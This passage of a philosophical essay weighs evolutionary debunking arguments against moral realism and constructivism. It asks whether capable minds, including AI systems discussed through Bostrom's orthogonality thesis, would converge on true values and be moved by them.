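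In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo argues that two of Street's views conflict. She claims that constructivism about practical reasons follows from every standpoint, and she is also a constructivist about epistemic reasons, which count in favour of a belief's being true. On the second view, what a person has reason to believe depends on her own standards. Guardo imagines a believer called Shannon who doesn't judge scientific hypotheses by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power. Street's case against the tracking account relies on those standards, so Shannon may have no reason to accept it. Shannon is peculiar, but she still has beliefs and reasons for them. So if constructivism about epistemic reasons is true, constructivism about practical reasons doesn't follow from every standpoint.

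Guardo thinks this does constructivists little harm, since actual realists accept the usual scientific standards. But it revives a worry that constructivism is trivial. If constructivism is itself a judgment about reasons, then by its own account it is true only relative to a standpoint, and a realist might say it is false relative to hers. Guardo replies that constructivism doesn't apply to itself, because it isn't a judgment about what any particular agent has reason to do.

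This answers the worry about triviality well, but it makes Berker's objection harder to answer. If the constructivist principle is true whatever anyone's attitudes are, constructivists believe in at least one attitude-independent truth about how reasons work. Berker notes that the dilemma can recur for any such truth that has no causal effects, whether or not it counts as normative. Constructivists would then have to explain how we came to know their principle.

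### What debunkers assume about knowledge

If Street's objections apply to constructivism as well as realism, someone might conclude that we have no moral knowledge on either view. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the objections assume about knowledge. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments, Explanatory Structure, and Anti-Realism*, Schafer (2016) distinguishes two forms of debunking argument and thinks realists can resist both.

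According to the argument from incredibility, realists who know where our moral beliefs came from should think it very unlikely that those beliefs are reliable. Schafer discusses Dustin Locke's example of a man, Jack, whom Martians brainwash into believing that protons cause certain streaks, because they like the sound of the word "proton". When Jack finds out, he should stop trusting his belief. Schafer thinks this is because Jack already knows a lot about how people come to be reliable about physics. To know how people come to be reliable about morality, we would need some moral beliefs. If we may use the ones we have, we will often conclude that evolution led us to care about things that matter. Otherwise, we have no evidence either way.

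Natural selection isn't random, and we can't estimate its chance of producing true moral beliefs without making moral assumptions. Things would be different if we learned that our moral beliefs came from a random process with a ten per cent chance of producing true ones. Schafer accepts that an unexplained match between our beliefs and independent moral facts is somewhat unlikely, and that this should perhaps lower a realist's confidence, but he denies that the drop should be large enough to destroy her moral knowledge.

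The argument from non-accidental truth relies on Setiya's condition that a believer's method must be reliable, and not just by accident. Schafer takes this to require an explanatory connection between the method's reliability and our use of it. Realists can't provide one for the most basic moral facts, because neither those facts nor the way we think explains the other.

But many antirealists have the same problem. Suppose an antirealist holds, as a basic claim, that things are valuable because we approve of them. This would explain how we can know what is valuable. But the basic claim didn't cause her to believe it, and her believing it doesn't make it true, so by Setiya's condition she can't know it. She could say, as Street does, that the basic claim is also true because of our attitudes, but then the same question arises about that further claim, and so on without end. Schafer concludes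 that the condition is too strong. He thinks a person can know something by relying on a basic ability that is reliable, even if it is reliable because of an accident in the distant past.

Schafer nevertheless thinks debunkers have found a real weakness in realism. A realist can explain how evolution led us to care about pain and can add that pain is bad, but at the most basic level nothing explains why our concerns match what is good and bad. If moral facts depend on our attitudes, they fit those attitudes by their nature. Constructivists must still accept a basic claim about how attitudes ground moral facts, but that claim helps explain why our attitudes are a reliable guide to those facts. Schafer treats this as one consideration among many and thinks it may favour views between the most robust realism and Street's constructivism.

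He is right that this is an advantage, and Berker's comparison doesn't remove it, because a theory can explain more than its rival even if we are no better placed to know that it is true. But the advantage is smaller for Humean constructivism than for a view on which moral facts depend on attitudes that everyone shares. Albert's attitudes don't make it true that his neighbour ought to save the child, so a Humean constructivist can explain why Albert is right only if his neighbour happens to have similar values.

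## Whether capable minds would converge on values

Albert and his neighbour are both human, so they probably share many values. Minds with different origins might start with no values in common. They could still converge, meaning that reasoning and better information could lead them to the same values. Anyone who expects capable minds to converge on the right values has to believe three things:

1. Capable minds would form true moral beliefs.
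2. Their beliefs would agree in content, so that they favoured the same aims.
3. The beliefs would move the minds that held them to act.

Debunking arguments concern our ability to know moral truths, so they bear directly only on whether capable minds would form true moral beliefs. If Tropman is right, constructivists have no advantage over realists in explaining how minds could know moral truths. But two minds could both have moral knowledge and still want different things, and a mind could know what it ought to do without caring about doing it.

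### Agents with coherent but different values

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street discusses imaginary people whose values are strange but perfectly coherent. The title refers to Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future as most people do, except that he doesn't mind what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. Street also discusses Allan Gibbard's example of the ideally coherent Caligula. Caligula has all the relevant information and reasons perfectly, and nothing he values counts against his aim of making people suffer, so on Street's view he has conclusive reason to torture them.

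Suppose that Caligula and one of his victims both know everything about who has reason to do what. They agree that he has conclusive reason to torture her and that she has conclusive reason to stop him. Neither is mistaken, so neither can change the other's mind by pointing out an error. Both act on perfect moral knowledge, but they haven't converged on values, because their agreement doesn't give them a common aim.

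In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke discusses a simpler example of Street's. One creature values only its own survival and another values only its own death. On Street's view, neither is correct or mistaken, but a creature that values both its own survival and its offspring's can make mistakes, since one value may bear on the other. Parfit objects that such a creature could be wrong only about the means to what it values. Katzke replies that values can also conflict in their content, since a creature can't consistently value both its own death and the survival of all creatures. This is a fair reply to Parfit, but it shows only that coherence rules out some combinations of values. Creatures that began with different values could still end up with different coherent combinations.

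*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on a later paper of Street's, summarises several of her replies to people who find her view of Caligula repugnant. She argues that hardly any actual human being could be as coherent as Caligula, and that his having such reasons would probably seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full and vivid detail. She adds that his reasons aren't ours, so we can condemn him and would be entitled to stop him. These replies may make the view easier to accept, but none of them gives Caligula a reason to change. The first reply also doesn't help with minds that aren't human. Guardo quotes Street's statement that similarities in our reasons depend on "the existence of a shared human nature".

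According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian constructivists hold that moral reasons bind all rational beings because they come from our nature as rational agents, not from our interests or desires. Kantians therefore deny that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, whatever his origins. Katzke attributes to Stephen Darwall the narrower suggestion that only one coherent set of values is possible for all *moral* agents. That may be easier to defend, but a mind might be very good at planning without being a moral agent.

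Parfit doubts that universal agreement would make a belief true. If every atheist disappeared, the belief that God exists would be "true for" everybody, but God might still not exist. Katzke answers that the Kantian claim concerns what every possible agent is committed to, not what the surviving agents happen to believe. Parfit's objection bears on whether the shared values would be correct, but it doesn't show that agents wouldn't share them.

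A bigger obstacle to convergence is that agents can be capable without being coherent. Korsgaard's Mafioso fails as a rational agent, but he may still run a successful criminal business. Her argument, if it works, shows what he is committed to valuing, but not that he will notice this commitment or change his ways if he does.

### Realism and minds with other histories

If realism is true, Caligula is wrong to torture people, however coherent his values are. Two true beliefs about the same moral question can't conflict, so minds that all found the moral truth would agree about it. Realists can therefore explain more easily than Humean constructivists why minds with true moral beliefs would agree. But they have difficulty explaining why minds with different histories would all find the truth, and the third-factor accounts that defend human moral knowledge may not help.

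Skarsaune's account applies to any creature that evolved to enjoy certain things and to value what it enjoys. McKay mentions Michael Ruse's example that if we had evolved to be more like bees, we might have felt a duty to kill unproductive males. Skarsaune could say that such creatures would be right to think that the things they enjoyed were good for them, but this wouldn't make them right about killing the males. Skarsaune's explanation of how humans came to believe that pain is bad also wouldn't apply to a mind that feels neither pleasure nor pain, though such a mind might learn this in some other way.

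Searle raises a similar problem for another realist, Erik Wielenberg, in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If perceiving moral truth depends on having evolved to form pair bonds and share the care of young, humans might be the only species in the universe that can do it. Searle imagines Wielenberg replying that intelligent aliens would also need a long childhood to learn their culture. Searle responds that a species might instead pass knowledge directly from parent to offspring. Searle can't picture such a species but thinks it is possible, given how efficiently DNA stores information.

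Realists could avoid this problem if reason alone were enough to find moral truths. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) defend a view of this kind in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They start from a difficulty that troubled the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought it rational both to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's good impartially, but couldn't show which should take priority when they conflict. As Hauskeller explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), this kept Sidgwick from concluding that there is only one rational answer to what we ought to do.

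De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution settles the conflict between self-interest and universal benevolence. Selection explains why we judge that we should favour ourselves and our relatives, and this undermines those judgments. It doesn't explain the principle of universal benevolence, which requires us to give any stranger's good as much weight as our own, because following it would hardly have helped our ancestors to reproduce. They conclude that we know the principle through reason. If they are right, a mind with a completely different history could discover it too.

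Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, argues that this appeal to evolution defeats itself. If it undermines our partiality, it also undermines our conviction that suffering is bad, which selection explains at least as easily. If we can defend that conviction despite its origin, we may be able to defend partiality too. The objection is especially serious for someone who hopes for convergence. The principle of universal benevolence specifies whose good to promote but not what their good is. An alien could accept it, see nothing bad in suffering, and impartially promote something we regard as worthless. In a paper with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, Crisp (2025) revisits their argument and, taking account of disagreement between equally competent thinkers, defends a more sceptical position.

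### Whether reflection can escape its starting points

McKay's argument that moral reflection is not autonomous gives further grounds for doubting that reason would lead different minds to the same values. He is replying to William FitzPatrick, whose view resembles that of de Lazari-Radek and Singer. FitzPatrick thinks we believe that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because we have grasped what makes it wrong, for example that it is cruel and demeaning. McKay asks how we could recognise that these features make an act wrong unless we already had some notion of what makes acts wrong, and where we could have got that notion if not from evolution. He compares us to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data, which he can't make accurate by reflecting on them, however carefully.

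De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that universal benevolence isn't part of the bad data, because selection didn't give it to us. McKay considers Shafer-Landau's similar suggestion that selection probably didn't distort our belief that all people have equal moral value, since holding it brings no clear selective advantage. McKay replies that our moral starting points probably don't track the truth whether or not selection shaped them. If it did, the problem is that selection doesn't respond to moral truth. If it didn't, they lack what normally makes a basic mental ability reliable. He thinks cultural evolution is no better, since moral beliefs can spread because they bring wealth, children or military success.

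The obvious objection is that we know quantum physics even though selection didn't favour that knowledge. McKay agrees, but points out that physicists start from simple judgments about objects, numbers and causes, and selection favoured getting these right. Moral reflection would be comparable only if reason could provide moral starting points of its own. McKay allows that it might provide some formal ones. For example, anyone who understands the concept of goodness may be able to see that if one thing is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third. But he denies that anything substantive follows.

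McKay seems to have the stronger argument. Universal benevolence is not a formal principle, and a father who cares more about his own son than about a stranger's hasn't misunderstood the word "good". If McKay is right, minds with different origins might all rank outcomes consistently and still disagree about which are best.

### Reliability and agreement

Setiya thinks moral knowledge requires that our reliability about morality be no accident. He argues that this is possible only if moral facts and moral beliefs are connected by their nature. Constructivists can provide this connection by saying that our beliefs make the facts what they are. Some realists, whom Setiya calls externalists, instead say that the facts come first, and that a person has moral concepts only if she is disposed to apply them correctly.

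Kurth (2013), in a review of Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong*, explains Setiya's objection to the basic versions of both views. These versions tie having moral concepts so closely to having correct moral beliefs that anyone with the concepts must be reliable. If the moral facts are also the same for everyone, then everyone with the concepts must largely agree. But people disagree deeply about morality, and some are badly wrong. A constructivist could say the facts depend on a whole community's beliefs, which would allow individuals to be wrong. But then communities could not go badly wrong, and different communities would have to agree.

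A constructivist can reply by denying that the moral facts are the same for everyone. Dunaway notes in *Epistemological motivations for anti-realism* that the implausible agreement disappears if moral facts are relative to believers, an approach he finds in Schafer's work. Each person can then be reliable about what is true relative to her, however much she differs from others. This is a good reply to Setiya, but a constructivist who gives it can no longer expect reliable minds to agree.

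Setiya's own solution is to connect moral facts with human nature. He suggests that humans are by nature disposed to believe moral truths when they know the relevant non-moral facts. Like "cats have four legs", which is true even though some cats have lost one, this claim is meant to allow for exceptions, so many people can be wrong about morality. Machuca (2014), in a review of *Knowing Right from Wrong*, notes that Setiya admits the empirical evidence is meagre and speaks of "hope" and "faith" that humans are like this. Setiya still thinks human nature explains ethical knowledge, according to the abstract of a 2024 paper listed by PhilPapers. Even if he is right, it remains unclear whether a mind without human nature would be reliable.

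Suppose that humans and aliens have reached conflicting moral views, and that the humans are right. Kurth reports that, for Street, a realist who cites the truth of her own moral beliefs as proof that she is reliable is like someone who claims to have won a lottery just because she has a ticket. Setiya answers that our evidence for moral beliefs consists of non-moral facts, such as how much an act hurts someone, and that these facts support the beliefs of whoever is right. Machuca objects that the two sides may agree about those facts but disagree about what they support. Setiya admitted in an interview with Richard Marshall that he can't prove people wrong if they reject his standards of moral reasoning. So even if the humans know the moral truth, they may have no argument that would convince the aliens of it.

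### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even a mind that formed true moral beliefs might not act on them. In humans, seeing something as called for usually comes with some motivation to do it, as the adaptive-link account requires. A mind with a different history might lack this connection. It could learn which acts are wrong without being motivated to avoid them, much as we might learn which acts are illegal in a country we will never visit.

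Some realists think nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. On that view, a mind that isn't moved hasn't fully grasped that the act is wrong, and we have to ask whether it could. In a passage that IEET reproduces, Shaun Nichols imagines intelligent, rational and well-informed Martians who don't believe it is wrong to torture puppies, because they lack the emotions that make humans condemn it. Nichols thinks nothing independent of our emotions makes our view right and theirs wrong. A realist can reply that the Martians are missing a fact, but if noticing that fact takes emotions like ours, more intelligence won't help them notice it.

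Nick Bostrom considers this question for artificial intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that the thesis could be true even if moral realism is. Suppose every fully rational agent would understand the objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. An AI system could still be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack some other ability needed for full rationality or a full understanding of morality. Korsgaard could accept this too, since she can say that such a system, like the Mafioso, is capable but not fully rational.

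In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) ask whether a society with advanced AI would come to aim at what is really good. They think widespread, accurate and motivating convergence is unlikely, and this is roughly what convergence on the right values requires.

Someone might use Street's dilemma to argue that advanced AI systems won't come to share our values just by becoming more intelligent. If the dilemma establishes Humean constructivism, a coherent system with very different values need not be making any mistake that further reasoning would correct. If Tropman is right, the dilemma doesn't favour constructivism, so this argument fails. Its conclusion may still be true, because Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on constructivism. Tropman's argument also gives little support to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the moral truth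 and act on it. Anyone with that hope would still have to explain how the system would find the truth and why it would care about it.

An AI system that learns from human writing takes its starting points from us, because that writing expresses values that evolution and culture gave to people. It may agree with us about many moral questions, much as Albert agrees with his neighbour. But if McKay is right about starting points, this agreement is little evidence that we are correct. The system might also learn to predict what people would judge to be wrong without acquiring any motive to avoid it.
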